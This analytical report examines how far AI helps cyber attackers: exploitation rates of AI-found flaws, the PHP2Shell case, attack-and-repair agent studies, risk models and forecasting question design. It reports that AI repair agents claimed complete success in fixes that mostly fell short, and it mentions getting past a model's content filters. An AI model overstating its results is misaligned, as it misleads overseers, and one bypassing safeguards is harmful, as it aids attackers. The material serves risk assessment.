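Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, combined two lists of vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery and checked them against the company VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities on the combined list, or 1.3%, compared with Garrity's figure of 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.3% figure runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

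Garrity looked at Project Glasswing separately. Its 23,019 reported findings had led to only 126 published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. Garrity concludes that AI-found vulnerabilities are no more likely than others to be exploited, and that the danger has so far been overhyped.

The two percentages aren't really comparable. To get 1.4%, Garrity divided the 495 KEVs that VulnCheck added in the half-year by the number of CVEs published in that period, which works out to about 35,000. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Many AI-found vulnerabilities had been public for only weeks.

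A fairer comparison would use only new vulnerabilities. Roughly 200 of the CVEs published in the half-year, or about 0.6%, reached the catalogue within 31 days. Even counting every KEV less than a year old as new would raise the rate to only 1%. The 1.3% for AI-found vulnerabilities looks slightly high by comparison, but the difference could easily be chance, and some of those vulnerabilities may not be new either.

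The exploitation rate for AI-found vulnerabilities will probably rise. In the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, so attackers had had little time by the end of June to exploit the vulnerabilities the project found.

None of these percentages measures attacker uplift. The 1,061 vulnerabilities are mainly ones that defenders found and reported, noting that AI had helped. Attackers don't disclose when AI helps them find flaws, so even if they had used it to discover 50 of the 495 KEVs, Garrity's result could still have been 14 out of 1,061. The study also wouldn't detect attackers who use AI to exploit flaws that people found, which exploit_agent can do. And a low rate might mean that defenders patched in time, in which case it would reflect the patching more than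 what attackers could have done.

The counts of quick exploitation are more informative about attackers. Roughly 200 CVEs were exploited within 31 days, almost the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). Total KEVs rose 10% from the previous six months, while published CVEs rose 45%. If AI was helping attackers exploit many more new flaws quickly, the effect hadn't shown up in this catalogue by June.

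Chauvin expects it to. In 2025 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added about 240 entries to its own KEV catalogue, while about 4,000 new vulnerabilities were rated "critical". Chauvin thinks attackers didn't exploit most of the rest because they lacked the time to write exploits, and that AI will remove this limit. The VulnCheck data can't confirm or refute this prediction, because they end about three months before attackers could download GLM-5.3.

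There is little data from the second half of the year. The jump in zero-day exploits that Google counted in August fits Chauvin's prediction of more exploitation, but one month may be unusual. We also can't use Google's count to extend VulnCheck's series, because catalogues differ greatly in what they include. For example, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its KEVs against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those.

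### PHP2Shell

PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026, the disclosure of two critical flaws in PHP itself, together called PHP2Shell, showed how quickly defenders' discoveries can give attackers an opportunity.

Researchers had suspected a problem in 2024 but couldn't work out how anyone would exploit it, according to the BBC's Joe Tidy, quoted in Tredger (2026), *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*. In August 2026 the security firm Calif tried again with AI. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that Calif worked through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found one of the flaws and that another firm, Wiz, independently discovered both flaws. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's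 *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, getting from the old bug to working exploits took two weeks.

*PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), Wiz's own account, credits AI mainly with developing the exploit. The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade. To use them, an attacker had to combine several mistakes and adapt the attack to each target's memory layout, which took repeated testing and debugging. With frontier models, Wiz adapted working exploits to several applications within hours. Wiz took over test installations of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla without an account on any of them.

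Unusually, this result has something close to a baseline. People had suspected the flaw for two years without finding a way to exploit it, and then two AI-assisted teams did so in weeks. But nobody has said how hard the earlier researchers tried, and both teams were experts. The case is therefore good evidence that AI helps experts write difficult exploits, but much weaker evidence that it helps beginners.

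**The leak.** OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and several security and hosting companies spent two months preparing fixes and other protections. They tried to keep the flaws secret until the patch was ready because AI can quickly turn a newly revealed flaw into an exploit. Telling more companies protects more customers but makes a leak more likely. If 20 organisations know a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 18%.

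On 20 October, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), somebody leaked on a discussion site that two serious PHP flaws would be made public on 22 October. The post gave a severity score and the CVE numbers but didn't explain how the flaws worked. The security company watchTowr then confirmed the information. That evening, PHP's maintainers announced that they would release the patch the next day, a day ahead of the leaked date.

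Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patch came out. Some attackers may have worked out where to look after the leak, or they may have found the flaws earlier. Their attempts may not have succeeded. Many websites went offline on 21 October, but Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that their operators shut them down as a precaution, so the outages aren't evidence that anyone had hacked them.

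OpenAI has published a five-stage plan for handling AI-found flaws. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

Tzadik and colleagues write that PHP's fix corrects the underlying problem and so removes every variant, including some that Wiz hadn't described publicly. Such a patch can eliminate zero-days that attackers found and defenders didn't, an effect that Chauvin's subtraction leaves out.

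Only the four newest branches of PHP received the patch. One security company counted about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported an older version, 59% of those that reported a version. Some may have had protection from another supplier, and the company didn't check whether each one was vulnerable. But any vulnerable machines without other protection stayed vulnerable after the flaws were made public.

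On 25 October, four days after the patch, an attacker used PHP2Shell to take control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three of the servers belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where the attacker stole passwords and other login details. Dream, an Israeli security firm, investigated the attack and suspects that the attacker has links to China (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026).

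The targets were firewalls running PHP 8.0.30, an old version that PHP's maintainers no longer fix. The attacker started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 promising targets and ran an automated attack that succeeded against about one in ten of those. To gain full control, the attacker also needed a Linux kernel flaw that had been public since May.

Dream found that the exploit was a "custom, non-public build" for this brand of firewall and wasn't a copy of any published exploit. Dream also found Claude Code installed on the attacker's machines, and an AI hacking tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. Google relied on the same kind of evidence in the May zero-day case.

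Even if the attacker built the exploit independently, they may not have discovered the flaws independently. The timing fits two explanations. The attacker may have learned of the flaws from the disclosure and built the exploit in four days, which seems possible given that Wiz adapted its own exploits within hours. Or the attacker may already have known about the flaws and hurried to use them before the firewall's maker could respond.

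### What AI added and what disclosure added

To separate the two effects, one would need to know how likely the attacker was to have a working exploit by 25 October under four different conditions. Here are invented figures:

| | Flaws still secret | Flaws disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker without AI | 1% | 15% |
| Attacker with AI | 3% | 60% |

With these figures, AI adds 2 percentage points while the flaws are secret and 45 points after disclosure. Disclosure adds 14 points for an attacker without AI and 57 for an attacker with it. Together they raise the figure from 1% to 60%, much more than the 2 points from AI alone plus the 14 from disclosure alone, because each makes the other more useful. No single number therefore describes how much of the attack was due to AI.

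The real attack is a single case in which an attacker who apparently had AI succeeded after disclosure. The most useful missing figure is the chance that the same people could have built the exploit in four days without AI. Tzadik and colleagues place the original exploit at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve. But the attacker knew from the disclosure that an exploit was possible and could find the flaws by reading the patch, so the task was easier than the one researchers had failed at in 2024.

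Defenders' own use of AI may also have contributed, because this attacker might never have known about the flaws if Calif and Wiz hadn't found them. That would be a downside of defensive discovery, not attacker uplift, which concerns the AI that attackers use. Two teams had found the same flaws independently, so an attacker could have found them too, and then every PHP website would have been exposed without a patch. Even if the discovery helped this attacker, it doesn't show that the defenders should have kept quiet.

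### Fixes that fail

A patch removes a flaw only if it works. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI agents on both attack and repair in five software environments. The solutions weren't public, and some of the flaws were real ones that the team had reported privately and nobody had yet patched. An attacking agent had to produce a working exploit. A repairing agent had to stop the attack without breaking the program. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

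| Environment | Attack | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The agents scored higher on repair in two environments and on attack in three. They also scored higher on repair in two other sets of tasks, both on cryptography. The answer to the question in the paper's title therefore depends on the software and the kind of flaw. The repair and attack scores use different criteria, so a gap of 0.1 doesn't mean that one side has a 10% advantage. Because the agents worked alone, the study measures what AI can do, not how much it helps a person.

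A model can also seem to favour defenders simply because it is bad at attacking. On 209 publicly known vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, exploited 161 and repaired 175. The older model would fix three fewer flaws for defenders, and it looks better for defence only because it exploited far fewer.

Stopping one exploit didn't always stop others. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 intervals in their tests during which the original exploit no longer worked and the code stayed the same. In 92 of them (18%), a different exploit succeeded. Many intervals came from the same sessions, and some involved unfinished repairs, so 18% isn't the failure rate of patches that software makers release.

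In a separate experiment, an attacking agent could read each change that a defending agent made. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but it also won whenever the repair broke the program, and the team reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one of those five, the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacking agent then read the patch and found another way in.

These results matter more as AI writes more of the patches. OpenAI's system produced a fix for each of its 948 Linux flaws, and Fikar notes that the kernel's maintainers now have to review them. An agent's own assurance that a fix works isn't enough, since the agent reported complete success in 12 of the repair attempts that Heldt and colleagues checked, and nine of those 12 fell short of full marks.

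Failed fixes can undo much of the benefit of a thorough search. If attackers find a of N flaws, defenders find d, and a share w of defenders' fixes work, attackers keep a × (1 − w × d/N) of their flaws on average. For example, when attackers find 500 of 1,000 flaws and defenders find 990, attackers keep 5 if every fix works and about 55 if one fix in ten fails.

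## Turning a defensive result into an estimate of uplift

When experts use AI to find a serious flaw, a forecaster has to decide how far to revise an estimate of AI's help to attackers. One approach is to treat the news as evidence for or against a claim about uplift. Another is to split an attack into stages and judge which of them AI improves. Every probability below is invented for illustration unless it comes from a named study.

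### How far the news should move a forecast

Take the claim that low-skilled attackers will at least double their rate of successful attacks within a year, and suppose the forecaster starts by giving it a 20% chance. A team of experts then announces that it has found a serious flaw with a restricted model. The forecaster needs to judge how likely this news was if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. Bayes' rule turns the two judgments into a new estimate:

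> new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if the claim is true ÷ chance of the news if it is false)

However brilliant the find, experts with a strong model would probably have found something whether or not beginners were about to benefit, so the forecaster puts the chance of a find at 95% if they were and 75% if they weren't. A 20% chance that beginners were about to benefit means odds of one to four, or 0.25. Multiplying by 95/75 gives 0.317, which is a chance of 24%.

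Now suppose that untrained people in a trial complete attacks on practice networks with a tool that anyone can download. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the claim is true and only 10% if it is false. The odds rise sixfold, so the estimate rises from 24% to about 66%. If the untrained people had failed, the estimate would have dropped to 12%.

The forecaster needs to take the experts' find into account when estimating the 60% and 10%, because both results reflect the same progress in models. If the forecaster ignored the find, and untrained people can succeed only when models are good enough for experts to succeed too, then the trial makes the find redundant, and the right answer is the 60% that the trial alone would give.

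An error of six points is small, but it grows with repetition. Suppose a forecaster treated ten announcements by experts as independent, each 95% likely if the model helps beginners and 75% likely if it doesn't. The forecaster's estimate would rise from 20% to 73% without any new information about beginners. Once experts have used a model to find one serious flaw, they will almost certainly find another, so the second announcement should hardly change the estimate. As evidence of help to beginners, Project Glasswing's thousands of flaws are closer to one observation than to thousands.

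The case of the unskilled attacker who broke into 14 companies with Claude Code and Codex closely resembles the successful trial, but, as with Otto's plugin flaw, nobody knows how many other beginners tried and failed. If thousands did, at least one such success was likely even if AI rarely helps. Suppose the chance of seeing one was 90% if AI often helps beginners and 60% if it rarely does. The case would then raise the forecaster's probability that AI often helps from 20% to only 27%.

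### Which stages the AI improves

Bayes' rule gives the chance that uplift is large, but not its size. To estimate that, divide an attack into finding a flaw, exploiting it, delivering the exploit to a victim and completing the crime. If each figure is the chance of success for an attacker who has got through the earlier stages, the overall chance is their product:

| Attacker | Find | Exploit | Deliver | Complete | Overall |
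| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-skilled, no AI | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.006% |
| Low-skilled, AI helps find | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.24% |
| Low-skilled, AI helps find and exploit | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2% |
| State, no AI | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 26.9% |
| State, AI helps find | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40.3% |
| State, AI helps find and exploit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51.8% |

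When AI helps only with finding flaws, the beginner's success rate rises 40-fold but gains just 0.23 percentage points, while the state's rises 1.5-fold and gains 13 points. Even if the AI always found a flaw, the beginner would succeed only 0.6% of the time, because nearly every attack would still fail at one of the other three stages.

With help in both finding and exploiting bugs, the beginner succeeds 1.2% of the time, 200 times the original rate, and the state's gain nearly doubles to 25 percentage points. For the beginner, help with finding alone adds 0.23 points and help with exploiting alone adds 0.02, but the two together add 1.19. Help with one stage adds little while the other remains an obstacle. A defender's result that includes a working exploit is therefore much more worrying than one that ends with a bug report.

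The calculation also changes if the flaw is already public. The beginner is then nearly certain to find it, and raising the chance of exploiting it from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the beginner's overall chance of success from 0.6% to 3%. This gain of 2.4 percentage points is twice what the beginner got from help with both finding and exploiting an unknown flaw.

Something like this experiment took place in 2017. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (programs that spread from machine to machine on their own). Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Because of the leak, the attackers didn't have to find the vulnerabilities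 or do most of the work of exploiting them, but they had to do the rest themselves. Halstead and Righetti conclude that developing such exploits is the main technical obstacle to a destructive worm. They also note that states have carried out the recent major worm attacks, so the episode is better evidence about attackers who are already good at the other stages than about beginners.

The table leaves out lower costs, which may be a state's main gain from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative method that measures cost directly. That method's developers drew on more than 12,000 real incidents, looked for steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources, and estimated how much cheaper AI makes each one.

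### From one attempt to total harm

Total harm also depends on the number of attempts and the harm per success. Suppose that 10,000 beginners each make ten attempts a year, that 20 state groups each make 50, and that AI helps only with finding:

| | Beginners | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a year | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes without AI | 6 | 269 |
| Successes with AI | 240 | 403 |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $5 million |
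| Extra harm a year | $12 million | $670 million |

The beginners gain more successes, but the states do far more extra harm. If AI also doubles the number of beginners and lets each make five times as many attempts, their successes rise from 240 to 2,400 and the harm they do reaches $120 million. A defender's result gives no information about these multipliers. They depend more on access to the best tools, computing power and economic incentives, which the Bank for International Settlements expects to matter in the medium term (*A Mythos moment?*, 2026).

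### What experts estimate

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a checklist for claims of this kind. They ask for the *marginal risk*, meaning the risk that a model adds to what existing technology already makes possible. An analyst should:

1. name the threat and the attackers;
2. describe the risk that exists without the model;
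3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence of added risk;
5. consider how defenders could respond;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They then applied it to automated bug-hunting with open-weight models and judged the marginal risk to be low, partly because they knew of no attacker who had done it successfully. That judgment is out of date, but they wrote down its assumptions, including that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, so a reader in late 2026 can see which parts to check again.

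The checklist produces no numbers, but SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring AI risk, has tried to get them from experts. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), asked about a single step of an attack, in which a criminal gang that has already tricked its way into a large company tries to build and install working malware. The experts were to assume that the gang succeeds 25% of the time without AI. They then saw five hacking challenges from a test called Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each challenge, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that challenge was the hardest its AI could solve.

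The experts thought the models of early 2025 would raise the gang's chances to 30–35%, and a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise them to 40–65%. That last range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. On the fourth challenge, the three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, while both experts in the other settled on 33%. The group with the higher estimates thought many gangs lack the technical skill that such a model would supply. The other group thought real malware work is much messier than a challenge and few criminals know how to use a model well.

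Agreement within a group is weak evidence here because the experts had heard each other's arguments. One member of the higher group raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after the discussion. The panel was also very small. Seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question, and the organisers excluded two for misunderstanding a question.

Murray and colleagues later built models of nine complete attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For gangs that break into small firms through a web application and demand a ransom, they estimated the yearly harm without AI as

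> 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

These inputs are very uncertain. The team thought there could be between one and 40 such gangs, each making between 75 and 500 attempts a year, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. An estimate of AI's effect in dollars includes all of this uncertainty, plus any uncertainty about AI itself.

Nine experts then estimated how AI would change each input to the ransomware model, discussed their answers and revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, though this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. They also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range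 varied from 0.8 for one expert to 0.08 for another. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently having overlooked that figure.

The process took so much of the experts' time that the team used a language model to simulate five kinds of expert for the other eight attacks. On the ransomware model, which both the human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as high. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, are developing a similar method because human panels take months to organise. Even if simulated experts agree with human ones, both may be wrong, since nobody has measured the true values.

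AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine attacks, with no consistent pattern by attackers' skill. It reduced the expected harm in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute these reductions partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools would hinder the attackers and whose ranges were narrower than those in the no-AI estimates, which lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The "current" AI in their estimates also dates from 2025, before models became good at writing exploits.

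Halstead and Righetti avoided that problem by asking a conditional question. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record), with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. They asked respondents to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop worm-grade exploits within three months of full-time work. On that assumption, the risk model implied that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Direct estimates put the increase in risk at three to five times.

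Such an estimate remains useful even if progress is faster than expected. The median expert thought AI would reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Mythos Preview, and they could not rule out that an open-weight model of similar strength would be enough. GLM-5.3 may be such a model. Giving it to moderately skilled hackers for three months would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

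It isn't clear who can best make these estimates. Few people know both AI and hacking well, and the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate uplift for a single step of a cyberattack.

### Stages that depend on each other

Multiplying the average success rates for each stage of an attack can give the wrong chance of completing them all. Suppose that one beginner in ten is talented and gets through each of two stages 90% of the time, while the others get through each 10% of the time. The average for each stage is 18%, and multiplying the averages gives 3.2%. The true figure is 9%, because half of the beginners who get through the first stage are talented, which raises the average success rate at the second stage to 50%. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for the chance of each step given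 success at the one before, but an expert may still base the answer on the ordinary average.

AI adds another connection between the stages of an attack, since a model that is good at finding flaws is probably also good at exploiting them. A forecaster who raises the probability of success at one stage and leaves the others alone may therefore underestimate uplift. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that can represent such connections. Somebody still has to estimate the strength of each link.

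The number of attacks can also depend on how well they work. In a discussion below SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter pointed out that attacks may multiply once they become profitable, and that companies losing money will improve their defences. SaferAI's models include neither effect. The commenter would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, so that the experts can take everything into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when answering a broad one.

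The commenter has the better argument about total harm, because these reactions could outweigh everything else in the model. Uplift for a single attempt depends less on them, and estimating it in stages at least shows where two forecasters disagree. SaferAI hopes to collect both direct and detailed estimates and check the detailed ones against the direct ones.

### Easier ways in

Most beginners can also try phishing, so their overall success rate rises by less than the 40-fold increase in the table. Suppose phishing already works 1% of the time. If a beginner tries both routes and they are independent, AI that helps only with finding bugs raises the overall success rate from 1.01% to 1.24%, a factor of 1.23. The claim that attackers will double their success rate is then false. If AI also helps with exploiting the bugs, the rate reaches 2.19%, and the claim is true.

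An attacker with time for only one route would gain even less. With help only in finding bugs, phishing is still the better choice (1% against 0.24%), so uplift is zero. With help in both stages, the attacker switches routes and gains 0.2 percentage points.

### Baselines that rise

The 40-fold increase also applies only if the beginner had no AI before. If a free model from last year already gives the beginner a 0.3 chance of finding a flaw, a new model that raises this to 0.4 makes the beginner 1.33 times as likely to find one. The claim about doubling "within a year" uses this kind of baseline, because attackers could already use AI a year ago.

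But a baseline that moves with each new model can hide a large cumulative change. If each model raises the chance of finding a flaw by a third, 13 models will bring it from 0.01 to about 0.4, though no single model will have doubled it. A government tracking AI's total effect on the risk should therefore use the same baseline date, such as the end of 2022, in every estimate.

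## Writing forecasting questions that separate capability from uplift

To answer a forecasting question, people estimate how likely an event is, then later check a *resolution source*, a document or dataset chosen in advance, to settle whether it happened. Two people who agreed on every fact about 2027 could still disagree about the answer to "Will AI give hackers significant uplift by the end of 2027?" One might point to a new model that broke into a simulated network, and the other to a trial in which beginners with a chatbot failed.

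Questions about AI and hacking can ask about five different things:

- capability: whether any AI system can do a task;
- access: whether a system that attackers can obtain can do it;
- uplift: whether people of a stated skill do better with the system than without it;
- use: whether real attackers have used it;
- harm: whether losses have risen above a baseline.

A Yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Attackers can use AI that gives them no uplift, and losses can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

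A complete question specifies the attacker, the comparison, the tools and human help allowed, the task, the AI's role, the resolution source and the deadline. It also needs a default outcome in case the evidence never appears. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that cyber thresholds are hard to set and evaluate. It advises AI companies to describe the attacks they worry about in scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stage of the attack and the likely damage. An uplift question needs all of these details plus a comparison.

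### Five faulty questions and their replacements

"Will AI be able to hack major software by the end of 2027?" is a faulty capability question. "Hack" could mean finding a flaw or exploiting one, and Epoch AI warns against conflating the two. If finding one is enough, Big Sleep did it in 2024. A complete version would be:

> By 31 December 2027, will any AI system, released or not, find a previously unknown flaw in a supported operating system, browser or website software, and build an exploit that lets an outsider run code on the machine? Anyone may operate the system, using any scaffold, the source code and unlimited computing power. People may test the results and ask for more, but may not point out the flaw or write any of the exploit. The result counts even if people or older tools could have done the same. The finders' published account settles the question if the software's maintainers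 confirm the flaw. If no such account appears by the deadline, the answer is No.

For access, a public forecast supplies the faulty wording. In May 2026, Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) gave an estimate that capability equivalent to Mythos Preview would reach the broader market, "potentially in adversarial hands", within 6 to 24 months. "Equivalent" could mean the same score on ExploitBench. It could also mean what Anthropic's researchers meant when they found GLM-5.3 strong at building complete exploits, in which case the forecast came true in September, before its own earliest date. Keeping the task the same as in the capability question avoids the argument:

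> By 31 December 2027, will someone complete the same task with a model and scaffold that anyone can download or rent, without special approval, for under $1,000 a month? An expert may operate the system, under the same rules about human help, and may bypass its safeguards. The result counts even if a restricted system completed the task first. The resolution source and the default are the same.

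This question allows an expert because it is about the system. Whether a beginner could get the same result is a question about uplift.

A RAND report runs these two together. After retesting its challenges with an AI agent, Sperisen and colleagues wrote that it was reasonable to assume that unskilled novices could exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". As a forecasting question, "Will novices soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems with AI?" has no number for "many", no date for "soon" and no comparison with novices who lack AI. The evidence behind the statement also came from an agent that researchers operated. A complete uplift question takes more words:

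> By 31 December 2027, will a randomised trial find that AI raises low-skilled people's success rate by at least 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero? Participants must never have found a vulnerability or written an exploit, and each group must have at least 100 people. Everyone gets eight hours, web search and free hacking tools. One group also gets an AI agent that is publicly sold or free to download, and the agent may run commands itself. The task is to break into a practice company network through a known flaw that has no ready-made public exploit. The organisers must publish their plan before they start, and the question will be resolved using their published results. If no trial qualifies, the question is void.

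The group without AI needs a search engine that doesn't show AI-generated answers. To measure only what a new model adds, the organisers would give the comparison group last year's model instead of no AI.

The usual faulty question about use is "Will criminals carry out a cyberattack that would not have been possible without AI?" Nobody can observe the same criminals without AI, so the replacement asks only about things that investigators can see:

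> During 2027, will a criminal group with no known state ties possess an exploit that AI helped to find or write, for a flaw unknown to the software's makers? A person must have directed the work. The exploit counts regardless of what other tools or experts the group used, whether it could have managed without AI, and whether it attacked anyone. The answer is Yes if a government agency, an AI developer or one of five security firms named in advance publicly reports such a case by 30 June 2028 and expresses high confidence in AI's role. Otherwise the answer is No.

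"Will AI cause $10 billion of cybercrime losses in 2027?" has the same problem with causes, and no organisation keeps such a total. The FBI does publish the losses that victims report to it each year, so a harm question can use those:

> Will the FBI's total for internet crime losses in 2027 be at least 25% higher than the average growth of the previous five years would predict? Losses count regardless of who caused them, what methods or tools they used, or whether AI played a part. The question will be resolved using the FBI's annual report. If the FBI has not published the report by 31 December 2028, or has changed what it counts, the question is void.

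Suppose losses were $10 billion in 2026 and had been growing by 15% a year. The trend would predict $11.5 billion for 2027, and the question would resolve Yes at about $14.4 billion or more. Much of the FBI's total comes from fraud that involves no software flaws, so a forecaster interested in hacking should use the narrower categories where they exist. Even then, a Yes could mean that more victims had reported their losses. Asking the same question about a crime that AI should barely affect would help show whether something other than AI had raised both figures.

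### What the labs' thresholds measure

It is tempting to use an AI developer's announcement as the resolution source, because announcements have dates and are easy to check. The large developers publish frameworks with thresholds that trigger extra precautions. Their wording differs:

| Framework | Key words on hacking | Comparison in the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None |
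| OpenAI, Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", without human intervention | None |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No cyber threshold | None |

Either of two capabilities puts a model at the High threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025): automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. A model could therefore reach the threshold after experts have already gained uplift. It could also reach it before people who can't get the model gain any.

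OpenAI uses a different test for biology. It rates a model High if the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. That wording specifies the attacker, the task and the baseline, and OpenAI could have written its cyber threshold the same way. When OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it includes a harm only if existing tools couldn't already bring it about. But it doesn't repeat that comparison in the cyber thresholds it uses to judge each model.

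In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI describes High differently, as covering models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that greatly helped skilled hackers but automated nothing might fit that description but not the framework's, so a forecasting question needs to quote the definition it uses.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a question about uplift, because it names a comparison and ties the threshold to additional expected harm. According to its glossary, however, the most direct evidence comes from "early warning evaluations", which measure a model's dangerous capabilities. The company adds scaffolds and extra computing to these tests to approximate what others might build with the model, and it may consult experts. It doesn't require anyone to compare attackers who have the model with attackers who don't, and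 it acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

Under the same framework, Google DeepMind considers a second baseline, what other public models can do, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model could therefore cross the uplift threshold, which assumes a world without generative AI, and still add so little to what attackers already have that the company releases it. The framework also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones, so announcing an alert doesn't mean that a model has reached the uplift level. The framework doesn't promise to tell the public about every crossing. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises it for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

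Amazon's evaluation of its model Nova Premier is a clear example of judging "uplift" by test scores. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) aimed to ensure that the model gave no material uplift in dangerous fields. For hacking, they used knowledge questions and 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, and Amazon's security staff tried to get the model to write malware and find new vulnerabilities. Nova Premier scored higher than its predecessor on the knowledge questions but solved no more of the challenges. Amazon judged it safe to release, although nobody had attempted the hacking tasks without the model for comparison.

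The scores also reflected both the model's ability and its safeguards. On one challenge, Krishna and colleagues found that the model had worked out the outline of an attack, but content filters stopped it before it wrote the exploit. Someone who got past the filters might have done better than the score suggests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate framework that it wrote to comply with a California law, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has its own cyber risk tiers. The question "Will a model cross the company's cyber threshold?" is therefore incomplete unless it names the document that sets the threshold.

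The omission would have misled forecasters in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. According to an outside summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the policy's requirements didn't drive that decision. A question about the policy's thresholds would have stayed at No. *Claude Mythos*, a post on the model's safety tests, raises the possibility that leaving hacking out of the policy was a mistake, or that Anthropic had deliberately moved the problem to Project Glasswing.

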